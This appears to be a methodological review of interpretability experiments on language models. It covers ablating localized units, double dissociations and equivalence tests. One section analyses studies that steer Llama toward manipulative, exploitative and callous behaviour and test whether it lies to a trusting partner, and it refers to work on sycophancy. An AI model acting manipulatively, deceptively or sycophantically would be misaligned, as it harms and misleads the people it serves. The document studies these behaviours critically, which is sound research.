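Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* that zeroing control units is not always harmless. They used the same ten pairs of stories to select units in 11 language models, then tested the models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. Zeroing the selected units did not do significantly more damage than zeroing random units or the least active ones. On a maths benchmark, zeroing the least active units did significantly more damage than zeroing the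 units selected for maths.

Jamaa and colleagues also selected units by contrasting hard sums with easy ones. Zeroing these units lowered scores on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than zeroing the theory-of-mind units did, so a localizer's name doesn't reliably indicate what its units do. Tsvilodub and colleagues could have also ablated units selected with sums to check whether pragmatics depends on theory-of-mind units in particular or on any units that help with difficult questions.

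### What it means when two abilities fail together

Neuropsychologists give less weight to associated impairments than to dissociations, because one injury can damage two systems that lie close together. Even if many patients have lost both abilities, they might all just have large injuries.

A single ablation can impair two abilities that rely on different units, even if those units are far apart in the model, because the localizer can select both groups. Suppose it selects 1,000 units, of which the model uses 500 only to infer beliefs and 500 only to interpret remarks. All of them might respond more to the belief stories, which are about people with aims. Zeroing all 1,000 would lower both scores even though the two abilities share no units. Zeroing each group of 500 separately would reveal this, but researchers don't know the groups in advance. They could look for them by ranking the selected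 units by their effect on each ability in half of the datasets, then ablating the top units from each list separately and testing on the other half.

A second possibility is that the abilities share something that isn't social. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested 13 of the models on entity tracking, in which a model reads what is in several boxes and has to say what one of them contains. This task doesn't involve beliefs or intentions, yet for most of the localizers, including those based on beliefs and on games, ablation lowered scores on it more than on theory of mind or pragmatics. The effects on analogies, another test of reasoning, were smaller or followed a different pattern.

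Entity tracking would help with Tom's keys and with much else in both groups of tests. Many of the theory-of-mind questions are about objects that change places, and some of the pragmatic questions ask where an object is. One of the two language tests, however, only compares a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. An ablation that impaired entity tracking could therefore lower the theory-of-mind and pragmatic scores while barely affecting the score on that test. Tsvilodub and colleagues accept that the abilities may share entity tracking in addition to social reasoning, but their results can so far be explained without shared social reasoning.

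Scoring questions about beliefs separately from questions about real locations would help here, as it would with HI-ToM in the Google team's experiment. One of Tsvilodub and colleagues' datasets has both kinds, but they used only the questions about false beliefs.

The pragmatic datasets allow a similar check. Some test deceit and sarcasm, which depend heavily on the speaker's intentions. Others test inferences such as taking "some" to mean "not all", which may depend more on habits of language. If the ablation damaged an ability to reason about minds that theory of mind and pragmatic tasks share, scores should fall more on deceit and sarcasm than on these inferences.

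Part of the association may also come from how they sorted the tests. They counted a dataset on tactless remarks as theory of mind, though they also annotated it as involving non-literal communication, and they counted stories about deceit as pragmatics. If similar questions appear in both groups, any ablation that lowers one score will tend to lower the other.

### The reverse arm

All of these results come from trying to impair theory of mind. The reverse test would ablate units for pragmatic reasoning and measure the effect on theory of mind. The closest anyone came was ablating units found by a localizer based on irony and deceit. That ablation did not specifically impair pragmatic reasoning, so its lack of effect on theory of mind is uninformative.

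A better localizer could use the same remark in two settings, such as "Lovely weather" said in sunshine and in a downpour, and ask what the speaker thinks of the day. The correct answers should be balanced so that no word is more common when the remark is ironic. The test becomes informative once ablating the selected units lowers pragmatic scores clearly more than ablating random units does. If theory-of-mind scores don't fall, pragmatic reasoning depends on something that theory of mind doesn't, which is only half of a double dissociation. If they fall too, the case that the two abilities share a mechanism becomes stronger, provided that entity tracking stays intact.

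Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, have a more precise method for selecting units. They use pairs of questions that differ in one detail and have different answers, and give each neuron a score:

score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how sensitive the model's answer is to a neuron's activity. A neuron therefore scores high only if it both responds to the detail and affects the answer, while a localizer checks only whether it responds. The ablation replaces the neurons' activity with what it would have been on the alternative question, which should do less general damage than setting it to zero.

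In one experiment, researchers selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models, then measured how changing them affected every other task. Changing the neurons for one social task lowered accuracy by an average of 7.9 per cent on other social tasks and 2.0 per cent on language, formal and physical reasoning tasks. Changing those for one physical reasoning task lowered accuracy by an average of 16.0 per cent on other physical reasoning tasks and 4.1 per cent on tasks outside that domain. Tasks in each domain also depended more on that domain's neurons than on those of other domains, so this experiment includes the reverse test that the work on pragmatics lacks.

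The social tasks cover emotions, beliefs, goals, relationships and norms, but not irony, hints or implied meanings. Adding pairs like the one with the remark about the weather would show whether pragmatic tasks depend on the same neurons as the social tasks, on the language neurons, or on a separate set.

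## Exploitation, deception and empathy: steering dark personality traits

Someone who is good at working out what other people feel can use that skill to comfort them or to cheat them. Psychologists therefore distinguish two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means understanding what another person feels, and it overlaps with theory of mind. Affective empathy means sharing the feeling, or at least caring about it.

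Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct towards callous and manipulative answers. They report that the model became callous but kept its cognitive empathy, and that it became more exploitative but not more deceptive. The first claim overstates the results, and the second relies partly on a task that may not measure deception.

### Two kinds of empathy in people

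If people have to share a feeling before they can understand it, brain damage that impairs affective empathy should always impair cognitive empathy too. Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry (2009), in *Two systems for empathy*, tested this on patients with frontal lobe damage. Eleven had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low and near the middle, and eight had damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, further out to the side. The first group had a deficit in cognitive empathy and the second in affective empathy, which is a double dissociation.

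The affective half of the dissociation is less clear than the headline result suggests. The affective score averaged two questionnaire scales, and the second group differed significantly from the others only on the scale for anxiety in tense situations, not on the one for concern for others. Ventromedial damage may also affect more than cognitive empathy. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which patients with this damage had weaker bodily reactions to pictures of people in pain.

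Berg and Lulla start from research on the Dark Triad, a group of three personality traits. Narcissism involves grandiosity and entitlement, Machiavellianism involves strategic manipulation, and psychopathy combines callousness with impulsive antisocial behaviour. They describe people high in these traits as having intact cognitive empathy and reduced affective empathy. One of the two studies they cite for this tested 139 students, and the correlation between psychopathy and cognitive empathy was −0.16, just short of significance. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, combined 14 studies with 5,328 people and found these correlations:

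| Trait | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.13 |
| Machiavellianism | −0.09 | −0.29 |
| Psychopathy | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People with more psychopathic traits therefore tend to report less of both kinds of empathy, and the confidence intervals for the two psychopathy correlations overlap. The pattern that Berg and Lulla wanted to reproduce in a model fits narcissism best.

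### Steering towards the Dark Triad

Berg and Lulla steered the model with sparse autoencoder features. To find them, they had the model respond twice to each of 140 statements from Dark Triad questionnaires, once as a manipulative person and once as a kind and honest one. They looked for the features whose activity differed most between the two sets of responses. The top three were labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

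For comparison, they also steered with three features whose labels matched keywords such as "narcissistic", and they ran the unsteered model with a prompt telling it to be deeply Machiavellian. They ran every condition five times on five instruments:

- **Short Dark Triad:** 27 statements about oneself.
- **Affective and Cognitive Measure of Empathy:** 36 statements about oneself, covering cognitive empathy, concern for others, callousness and enjoyment of others' suffering.
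- **Behavioral Decision Task:** 12 scenarios that Berg and Lulla wrote themselves, about exploitation, deception, callousness, aggression and grandiosity.
- **Moral dilemmas:** ten dilemmas in two versions each, one in which harming someone achieves little and one in which it achieves a lot.
- **Sender-receiver task:** six rounds in which the model sees the payoffs of two options and tells a trusting partner which one is better.

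The first three use a scale from 1 to 5. These are the main results:

| Measure | Unsteered | Three dark features | Machiavellian prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral Decision Task | 1.38 | 2.15 | 4.83 |
| Short Dark Triad | 2.56 | 3.31 | 4.66 |
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 | 5.00 |
| Enjoyment of others' suffering | 1.25 | 2.33 | 4.42 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.92 | 3.50 | 4.27 |

Berg and Lulla chose the steering strength and the number of features partly by how much these settings raised the behavioural score, so the rise in that score was to be expected. The pattern of changed and unchanged answers is more informative.

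### The two deception scenarios

Two of the 12 behavioural scenarios are about deception. In one, the model can let a colleague take the blame, and in the other it can hide a car's defect from a buyer. Both scored 1.00 with and without steering.

These scores are already at the minimum of 1, which could hide a decrease but not an increase. The results for the Machiavellian prompt imply that both scores can rise. Its mean of 4.83 over 12 scenarios is a total of 58 points out of 60. Because the total is only two points below the maximum, each deception scenario must have scored at least 3, assuming that the model gave a valid answer to all 12.

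So the lack of change under steering is a real result, but the contrast with exploitation is much smaller than it seems. Berg and Lulla name four scenarios with large increases, and all four started at 2:

| Scenario | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Report a colleague's error for personal advantage | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Claim credit for the team's work | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Let a beneficial misunderstanding persist | 2.00 | 3.60 |
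| Retaliate for a public insult | 2.00 | 3.40 |

These add up to 7 points. The mean rose by 0.77, or about 9.2 points over 12 scenarios, so the other eight rose by about 2.2 points in total. Those eight started close to 1, since the unsteered total was about 16.6. Without the two deception scenarios, the remaining six rose by an average of about 0.4. It is therefore fairer to compare deception's rise of 0 with 0.4 rather than 2, and with only two deception scenarios, a gap that small could easily come from their wording.

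As with the true statements in Buchan's experiment, a small change might not show in scores at the limit of the scale. Berg and Lulla could check this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each digit.

The result also depends on how they sorted the scenarios. Letting a misunderstanding persist and hiding a car's defect are much alike, because someone profits by keeping quiet in both, but they counted only the first as exploitation. Steering also made the model willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, which they counted as a moral dilemma. Their statement that deception was "completely unaffected" is therefore true only of the questions they labelled as deception.

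### A lying task with the same answers in every condition

There is no evidence that the sender-receiver task can detect a change in this model's honesty, although it should have been the better test because lying benefits the sender in three of its six rounds. The model gave the same answers in every condition Berg and Lulla report, including when the prompt told it to manipulate others for personal gain.

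As a check, Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs of the two options, and the model still recommended option B. The swap changes which option is better for the partner, so the same recommendation can be honest in one version and a lie in the other. Berg and Lulla call this a default preference for option B and take it as evidence that the model wasn't simply choosing the second answer on the list. That may be right, but the result also suggests that the model's recommendation didn't depend on whether B was the honest answer.

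A similar task detected changes when Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, on extreme answers to Dark Triad questionnaires. The average number of lies rose from 1.03 to 1.44 out of a possible three. The training answers included strong disagreement with "There is no excuse for lying to someone else", so the increase is not very surprising. The average covers all seven models, so it doesn't show that Llama's answers changed.

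Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may have made deception harder to increase than exploitation. This is possible, but to test it they would first need a task on which the model's honesty can vary.

Even with a better task, they would have only a single dissociation, because they have no intervention that changes deception without changing exploitation. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), which Berg wrote with two other colleagues, provides a good candidate. It steered features related to deception and role-play in the same Llama model. The model's truthfulness score on TruthfulQA was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, while its willingness to produce violent or toxic content hardly changed. The paper didn't measure exploitation or callousness. Testing these features on the 12 scenarios, and the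 dark features on TruthfulQA, would fill in the rest of the effect matrix, although a wrong answer on TruthfulQA can be a mistake instead of a lie.

### Cognitive empathy fell too

Berg and Lulla describe cognitive empathy as "intact" in their abstract and as modestly reduced in their results. The second description is better, because the score fell from 3.92 to 3.50, a total of five points across 12 statements. The standard deviation between trials was 0.00 before steering and 0.06 after it, so the fall was about seven times the larger standard deviation.

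Callousness rose by 1.96, nearly five times as much as cognitive empathy fell, so steering clearly affected the two unequally. But cognitive empathy followed the steering more consistently:

| Steering with the dark features | Cognitive empathy | Callousness |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted | 4.42 | 2.10 |
| None | 3.92 | 1.77 |
| Added, weak | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| Added, strong | 3.50 | 3.73 |

Cognitive empathy fell at every step down the table, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these features don't affect it. Callousness rose whether Berg and Lulla added or subtracted the features. They didn't steer with random features for comparison, so it is unclear how much of either change steering with any features at that strength would have caused.

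Another problem is that the model rated statements about its own ability to understand emotions, and nobody tested that ability. With the Machiavellian prompt, the rating rose to 4.27, probably because a skilled manipulator would claim to read people well. Self-reports have a similar weakness in humans. Shukla and Upadhyay cite a meta-analysis which found that self-reported empathy reflects people's motivation to empathise more than their skill. Motivation and skill can also vary separately. Scheffer and colleagues found that patients with ventromedial damage, which often impairs the ability to recognise emotions, were no more likely than other people to avoid empathising.

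Researchers could test whether the steered model still understands emotions by giving it questions with right answers. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues had patients name the emotion in photographs of eyes. Researchers could ask a language model what a character in a short story feels. So far, the evidence is only that steering changed the model's self-reported callousness more than its self-reported perceptiveness.

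### What an effect size of 10 measures

Berg and Lulla report that the rise in the behavioural score has an effect size of d = 10.62. Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect, so 10.62 sounds extraordinary. With the rounded figures, the calculation is:

d = (2.15 − 1.38) / √((0.05² + 0.09²) / 2) = 0.77 / 0.073 ≈ 10.6

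The numerator is an ordinary change of about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale, but d is huge because the denominator, the standard deviation, is tiny. Here the standard deviation measures how much one model's answers vary when it answers the same 12 questions five times, whereas in a study of people it measures how much they differ from one another. The model's answers hardly vary. Less random sampling would shrink the standard deviation further and push d towards infinity without making the model more exploitative. The Machiavellian prompt, whose five trials gave the same mean to two decimal places, has a d of 106.89.

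The same formula gives a d of about 9.9 for the fall in cognitive empathy. If a d of 10.62 is proof of a massive change in behaviour, then cognitive empathy did not stay intact.

These effect sizes don't show whether the results would hold for other questions or other models, though the scenario scores give a rough idea for other questions. The changes range from 0 to 2 points, with a standard deviation across scenarios of at least 0.75, so the average change of 0.77 is about one standard deviation. That is still a sizeable effect, and chance alone would rarely produce it, but it is a tenth of the published figure.

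The unmodified models that Lulla and colleagues tested had a standard deviation of 0.29 on the Short Dark Triad, compared with 0.02 across repeated trials of the one unsteered Llama. Steering raised Llama's score by 0.75, which Berg and Lulla report as d = 10.09. Dividing the increase by 0.29 instead gives 2.6, but this only compares it with the usual differences between models. Researchers would have to steer other models to find out whether steering works the same way in them.

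Berg and Lulla also repeated the main conditions with almost no randomness in the sampling and got similar scores. This confirms that the model's answers are stable, but it doesn't test whether the results hold for other models or questions.

### The three features one at a time

Berg and Lulla also steered with each of the three dark features separately, and these results come closer to a double dissociation. The last two columns give the share of dilemmas in which the model endorsed harm:

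| Feature | Behavioural score | Rise | Harm that achieves little | Harm that achieves a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | – | 20% | 20% |
| Manipulation | 1.57 | 0.19 | 30% | 36% |
| Disregard for rules | 1.72 | 0.34 | 20% | 30% |
| No consequences | 1.70 | 0.32 | 36% | 50% |
| All three | 2.15 | 0.77 | 48% | 50% |

The manipulation feature raised exploitation but not aggression or callousness. The no-consequences feature raised both aggression and callousness, with retaliation rising from 2.00 to 2.40 and ignoring bullying from 1.00 to 2.00. For a double dissociation, the no-consequences feature would also have to leave exploitation unchanged.

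Berg and Lulla don't claim that it does, and they call it the broadest of the three. Its rise of 0.32 is about 3.8 points over the 12 scenarios. Retaliation and bullying account for 1.4 of those points, and deception stayed at 1, so the other 2.4 must have come from the remaining scenarios. That is as much as the manipulation feature's entire effect of about 2.3 points. Some of it may have come from other scenarios about aggression or callousness, so we can't tell from the totals whether the feature spared exploitation, but they give no reason to think it did.

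The dilemmas point more clearly to overlap. The manipulation feature made the model endorse exploiting a child to help the family and smothering a baby to avoid capture. Only the no-consequences feature made it endorse hiding a disease from a partner. This looks like the start of a crossing pattern. But Berg and Lulla say that the model always rejected harm in five of the ten dilemmas. If that is true here, the no-consequences feature could reach 50 per cent in the last column only by making the model endorse harm in all five of the others, including the two about the child and the baby. The manipulation feature then did nothing on those dilemmas that the no-consequences feature didn't also do. (The claim about the five dilemmas may not hold in every condition, since the keyword features reached 56 per cent.)

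Berg and Lulla also say that the combined effect of the three features was greater than the sum of their individual effects, and infer that the features act in synergy. Their figures don't support this. The individual effects add up to 0.85 (0.19 + 0.34 + 0.32), and the combined effect is 0.77. For harm that achieves a lot, the individual increases add up to 56 percentage points, and the combined increase is 30. For harm that achieves little, the individual increases add up to 26 points and the combined increase is 28, a difference of one answer out of 50.

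In some scenarios, such as the one about the misunderstanding, the answer rose a lot only when all three features were used together. That doesn't require synergy inside the model either. Suppose the answer changes from 2 to 3 once some internal quantity has risen by 0.5, and each feature raises that quantity by 0.2. No single feature would change the answer, but all three together would, even though their effects only add up.

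### Self-report and behaviour

The clearest crossing in the data involves the features that Berg and Lulla found by keyword. They conclude that these features change only how the model describes itself, while the dark features also change its behaviour. They base this on comparing both sets at the same high strength, but the weaker dose of the dark features makes a better comparison:

| Steering | Short Dark Triad | Behavioural score | Harm that achieves little | Harm that achieves a lot |
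|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Dark features, weak | 2.72 | 1.60 | 18% | 40% |
| Keyword features | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |

The keyword features raised the self-report score more, and the weak dark features raised the behavioural score more. This meets the stricter definition of a double dissociation, at least for these questions.

It is less clear that the dissociation is between self-report and behaviour. In the behavioural scenarios, the model also reports what it would do, giving a number from 1 to 5 as it does on the questionnaire. The moral dilemmas are about actions too, yet the keyword features changed those answers more than the weak dark features did, and about as much as the strong ones. Subtracting the dark features also raised the share of harm the model endorsed, to 40 and 36 per cent, so almost any disturbance may change the answers to the dilemmas.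 Steering with random features would test this.

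## What the experiments share, and what a complete test needs

Random features are not the only thing missing from the experiments on language models. The table compares five of the main ones on whether they ran both arms of a double dissociation, and on six other requirements:

| | Vennemeyer and colleagues | Buchan | Google team | Tsvilodub and colleagues | Berg and Lulla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
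| Both arms run | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Room for scores to move | For praise; for agreement only on TruthfulQA | Downwards | Yes, for the changes tested | Yes | Upwards |
| Strengths matched by target effect | No | Only one arm | Only one arm | Only one arm | Only one arm |
| Control directions or units | None for steering | Random, on some statements | Placebo, compared by angle | Least active units | Keyword features, no random ones |
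| Test of the cross-effects | Size, with 95% intervals | Size only | p-values and 95% intervals | 95% credible intervals | Effect sizes over five repeats |
| General ability checked | None reported | Valid replies and their length | Exam questions, story facts | Language tests, entity tracking | In none of the five instruments |
| Replication | Three models | One model | Three models | 20 models | One model |

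No experiment meets every requirement, and most lack the second arm. Baez et al. and Ogasawara et al. ran both arms in their sycophancy experiments, and each found at least one cross-effect nearly as large as the target effect.

Intervening on one concept usually changed the other score when that score had room to change. Agreement with facts fell in Buchan's experiment, HI-ToM accuracy fell in the Google team's, and self-reported cognitive empathy fell in Berg and Lulla's. The main exceptions are Vennemeyer and colleagues' results for praise and for TruthfulQA. Their main experiment produced the cleanest matrix, but its baselines could have hidden a cross-effect between the two kinds of agreement.

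The experiments also tend to treat a small or non-significant cross-effect as no cross-effect. None of the five set a limit beforehand on how large a change would still count as "spared".

### Random directions that undid nearly every lesion

A large enough disturbance can change almost any behaviour, so a change is weak evidence until researchers compare it with the effect of a random direction. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows how misleading a result can be without that control. The researchers damaged language models until the models wrote like people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and then tried to reverse the damage.

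People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and leave out many small words, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little. The researchers switched off attention heads in 11 models while asking them to tell the story of Cinderella and explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A classifier trained on transcripts of people with and without aphasia scored the answers. It had a separate class for "model scrambles", such as endless loops and stray brackets.

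The researchers switched off heads until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 0.5, then restored every head they could without losing the effect. The targets were Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any type. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target.

They also built a difference-in-means direction for each target from the transcripts of patients and healthy speakers. If a lesion works by moving activations along this direction, removing the direction should reverse the lesion. They tried two ways of doing this, ablating the direction after every layer and pushing against it at a single layer, and they did the same with three random directions:

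| Intervention on the damaged model | Target type gone |
|---|---|
| Ablate the lesion's own direction | 53 of 54 lesions |
| Ablate a random direction | 51, 50 and 50 of 54 lesions |
| Push against the lesion's own direction | 95% of 1,728 trials |
| Push along a random direction, same length | 91% of 5,184 trials |

Given the results for the random directions, 53 out of 54 is hardly evidence that the lesions act through the aphasia direction, though it would have looked like excellent evidence without that comparison.

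The answers were also poor. After the researchers ablated a lesion's own direction, the classifier labelled 52 of the 53 changed answers as scrambles and none as healthy speech. By a cruder check, based on repetition and the share of English words, 35 of the 53 were not fluent. Pushing against the lesion's own direction restored fluent, healthy-looking speech in only 9.7 per cent of trials, compared with 5.2 per cent for a random push.

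The lesions may have been so easy to disrupt because of how the researchers found them. They had dropped every unneeded head from each lesion, so restoring any one of the remaining heads eliminated the effect. Lesions like these are probably fragile, and any further disturbance could push the answer into another class.

Random directions can also have almost no effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered a small model, Qwen 3.5-2B, from English to Chinese. The share of Chinese in its output reached 99.4 per cent with the real direction and 2.7 per cent with random directions of the same length. Steering from Chinese to English reduced the share of Chinese to 0.1 per cent with the real direction, while random directions left it at 86.6 per cent. An undamaged model's choice of language is apparently much more stable than an aphasia-like answer. The effect of a random direction depends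 on the behaviour, so researchers need to run the control separately for each behaviour they measure.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* also contains a crossing pattern. The researchers steered undamaged models towards each type of aphasia and had two experts label the answers to prompts that had played no part in choosing the settings. These are the shares that at least one expert gave each label:

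| Steering direction | Labelled Broca's | Labelled Wernicke's |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
| Wernicke's | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

The two directions had typical cosines of 0.79 to 0.90, so this is another case of similar vectors with different effects. But it is not a double dissociation between two language abilities, because each expert gave each answer only one label, and every answer labelled Broca's left one fewer that could be labelled Wernicke's. Scoring grammar and content separately would show whether each direction damages one and leaves the other intact.

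### Tuesday and Thursday as a placebo

A placebo direction stands for a real concept that should be irrelevant to the behaviour. Comparing against it can rule out that adding any meaningful direction would have the same effect. A random direction can't rule this out, because it usually doesn't correspond to any concept.

Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, used days of the week as a placebo in a study of the jealousy people feel when someone else outdoes them, which most people would call envy. Psychologists think this feeling depends on both how superior the other person is and how much the field matters to the person who loses. For example, losing a place on the baseball team to a better player hurts more if baseball is your dream than if you only joined for the course credit.

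For each factor, Shou and Guan collected 200 pairs of short stories that differed only in that factor, and computed a difference-in-means direction. They built the placebo direction the same way, from stories set on a Tuesday or a Thursday. Then they removed whatever each direction shared with the other two and scaled all three to the same length.

Shou and Guan steered eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families while the models rated the jealousy in new stories from 1 to 5. They added a direction for stories that the model rated low and subtracted it for stories that the model rated high. The superiority and relevance directions moved the ratings as predicted. The weekday direction had little effect, or a slightly negative one. They report these results in charts, without exact figures.

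Steering up from low ratings and down from high ones avoids floor and ceiling effects, but a vector that only disrupted the model might also produce the predicted changes, by pulling every rating towards the middle. The weekday direction helps to rule this out, because if general disruption were the cause, steering by the same amount along that direction should have had the same effect.

However, a placebo direction must also be shown to affect its own target. Shou and Guan don't report whether adding the weekday direction made a model more likely to say a story took place on a Tuesday. If it didn't, the vector may have been inert, and an inert vector would also leave jealousy unchanged. They also made their closest comparison at the layer where steering worked best in each model, for example layer 23 in Gemma-3-12B. Choosing the layer by the effects of the real factors favours those factors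 over the placebo, although their charts for the other layers show a similar contrast.

Days of the week are also a weak placebo because they have nothing to do with emotion, whereas the superiority direction might partly represent how unpleasant a story is. A direction for some other misfortune, such as illness, would be a stricter placebo. It would resemble the Google team's placebo, which kept the subject and changed only the attribute.

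The experiment doesn't test whether superiority and relevance work separately, because it measures only jealousy. Testing that would also require the model to rate how superior the other person is and how much the field matters, as each direction is added in turn.

### Choosing the tasks and the strengths

To find out whether sycophancy and warmth work separately in a model, researchers first need a test for each on which the unmodified model scores near the middle. The sycophancy test could have the model choose between agreeing with a user's false claim and correcting it, and the warmth test could have it choose between a warm and a cold reply with the same content. Both scores would then be percentages from similar choices, so they would be easier to compare than an accuracy and a rating.

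Researchers should choose individual questions on which the model's probability of each answer is moderate, say between 20 and 80 per cent. An average near 50 per cent is not enough, because a model that always agrees with half of the claims and never with the other half also scores 50 per cent, even though the probability of each answer is at its floor or ceiling. The agreement scores in the main three-way experiment had this problem.

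Researchers next need to match the strengths of the pushes along the two directions, because the same α can be a strong push along one and a weak push along the other. In Qwen3-30B, Vennemeyer and colleagues changed sycophantic agreement by 16.63 points on average, but genuine agreement by only 8.67 and praise by 9.34. In Qwen3-4B, the praise direction had an average cross-effect of 0.00 points, but it changed praise by only 3.86, and a stronger push might have affected the other behaviours as well.

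A better rule is to choose a target effect, such as 15 points, and find the α that produces it for each direction. The researchers find α on separate questions so that they don't select a strength because it happens to give a clean result. They then repeat the comparison at other target effects, such as 5 and 25 points, to see whether the cross-effects grow faster than the target effects.

Some directions may never reach 15 points. In Mistral-7B, Buchan's method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96 to 85 per cent at the strength that nearly eliminated it in Llama, so Buchan did not use Mistral to test for side effects. A larger α may not help. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering is unreliable mainly because the training examples point in inconsistent directions, and less because the push is the wrong size. Researchers can check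 this by measuring the cosine between the steering direction and the activation difference for each pair of examples. If the cosines are low, they need better examples before they can run that arm of the test.

### Steering, ablation and controls

The researchers then add each direction, subtract it and ablate it, and measure both behaviours every time. Full ablation has no strength to adjust, so its target effects may differ between the two directions. Partial ablation solves this:

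h' = h − λd(d·h)

Here λ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full ablation). If ablating the sycophancy direction changes sycophancy by 20 points and ablating the warmth direction changes warmth by 12, the researchers can lower λ for the sycophancy direction until sycophancy also changes by 12 points.

The experiments also need a run that adds both directions at once, because two vectors that look independent may have opposite effects on the same internal variable.

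The experiments use random directions of the same length, applied at the same layer, as controls. Three random directions provide little evidence about a single result, because even if the real direction is no different from them, it has a 1 in 4 chance of having the largest effect of the four. With 19, the chance is 1 in 20. The random directions also give a baseline for cross-effects. If they typically change warmth by 2 points, a 2-point change in warmth from the sycophancy direction is not evidence that it contains warmth.

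The placebo should resemble the concept as closely as possible. For warmth, it could be a direction for informal language, since warm replies tend to be informal. The researchers would have to confirm that this direction makes replies more informal before they conclude anything from its lack of effect on sycophancy.

### Coherent answers and new questions

A model that writes nonsense is neither sycophantic nor warm, so researchers should check that its answers still make sense. Buchan tried steering strengths from 0 to 4. At least 88 per cent of answers were valid at strengths up to 2, but fewer than 68 per cent were valid at 4. Researchers should report invalid answers as a separate category, because if they drop them, the remaining answers may come mostly from the questions that steering affected least.

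An AI judge may fail to detect that steering has broken a model's answers. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, the experts identified 77 steered answers as scrambles. The study's classifier agreed with at least one expert on 51 of them, while an AI judge did so on only 23. Both the classifier and the judge labelled one answer that ended in a long run of "ok" as Broca's aphasia. An AI judge that rates warmth could give a broken reply a low score, which would look like a change in warmth. People should therefore read a sample of answers from every condition. A general test such as MMLU can reveal damage that doesn't show in the wording.

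Finally, the researchers test the same directions, layers and strengths on new tasks, because an effect found on one task may not appear on another. For example, lesions that had produced Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia on one task produced the same type in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts, although they damaged the model's language in general. For sycophancy and warmth, new tasks could include longer conversations in which the model writes freely.

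Results can also vary within a task. Buchan found that steering had larger effects on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, and used this pattern to predict the effects on 12 new topics. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.84, but on whether zoos are ethical, the predicted reduction was 72 per cent and the actual reduction was 24 per cent. Researchers should report results for each topic as well as the average.

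Researchers should choose the layers in advance, or report every layer they tried, and repeat the whole test in models from several families. Each model needs its own directions and intervention strengths, but the rules for choosing them should stay the same.

### What the interaction contrast can show

Psychologists often summarise a two-by-two experiment with an interaction contrast. If E(A, X) is the effect of intervention A on behaviour X, the contrast is:

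I = [E(A, X) − E(A, Y)] − [E(B, X) − E(B, Y)]

The contrast I measures whether the effect on X minus the effect on Y is larger for A than for B. In the invented matrix that passed the test in the first section, I = (30 − 2) − (3 − 28) = 53 points. A value clearly above 0 shows that the two interventions have different patterns of effects.

But a nonzero contrast doesn't show that either cross-effect is absent. In the matrix that failed, the sycophancy direction raised warmth by 22 points, yet the contrast is still (30 − 22) − (4 − 28) = 32 points. With 500 independent questions in each cell, that is about eight standard errors from 0. If the warmth direction did nothing and the sycophancy direction raised only sycophancy, by 30 points, the contrast would be 30 even though neither direction changed warmth.

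Comparing the interventions on one behaviour at a time, as Shallice's definition requires, excludes this last case. With enough data, though, the failing matrix also meets that definition. With 500 questions, the 6-point difference in warmth is about 2.2 standard errors, so the interventions differ, but the sycophancy direction still has a large effect on warmth. To claim that this direction spares warmth, the researchers have to test its effect on warmth directly.

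### Testing that a cross-effect is small

To show that a cross-effect is negligible, the researchers need an equivalence test, which the Google team's results also lacked. Suppose they decide beforehand that a change of less than 3 points in either direction is negligible. They then run two one-sided tests, one of whether the change is above −3 and one of whether it is below +3. If both are significant at the 5 per cent level, they can conclude that the cross-effect is negligible by that standard. Equivalently, they can check that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −3 and +3. The interval is 90 per cent rather than 95 because each test leaves 5 per cent at one end.

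Here is how this works for a model that gets 70 per cent of questions right, both with and without steering, when the researchers use 500 different questions in each condition. The standard error of the difference is:

SE = √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.029

The standard error is 2.9 percentage points, so the 90 per cent interval extends 1.645 × 2.9 = 4.8 points on either side of the observed difference. That difference is exactly 0, so the interval runs from −4.8 to +4.8 points. The experiment therefore can't exclude a change of 3 or even 4 points.

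To bring the interval within 3 points, the researchers need:

n = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (1.645 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,260

This number of questions per condition is enough only if the observed difference is 0, but the observed difference will vary by chance even when the true difference is 0. An 80 per cent chance of passing the test would require about 4,000 questions per condition.

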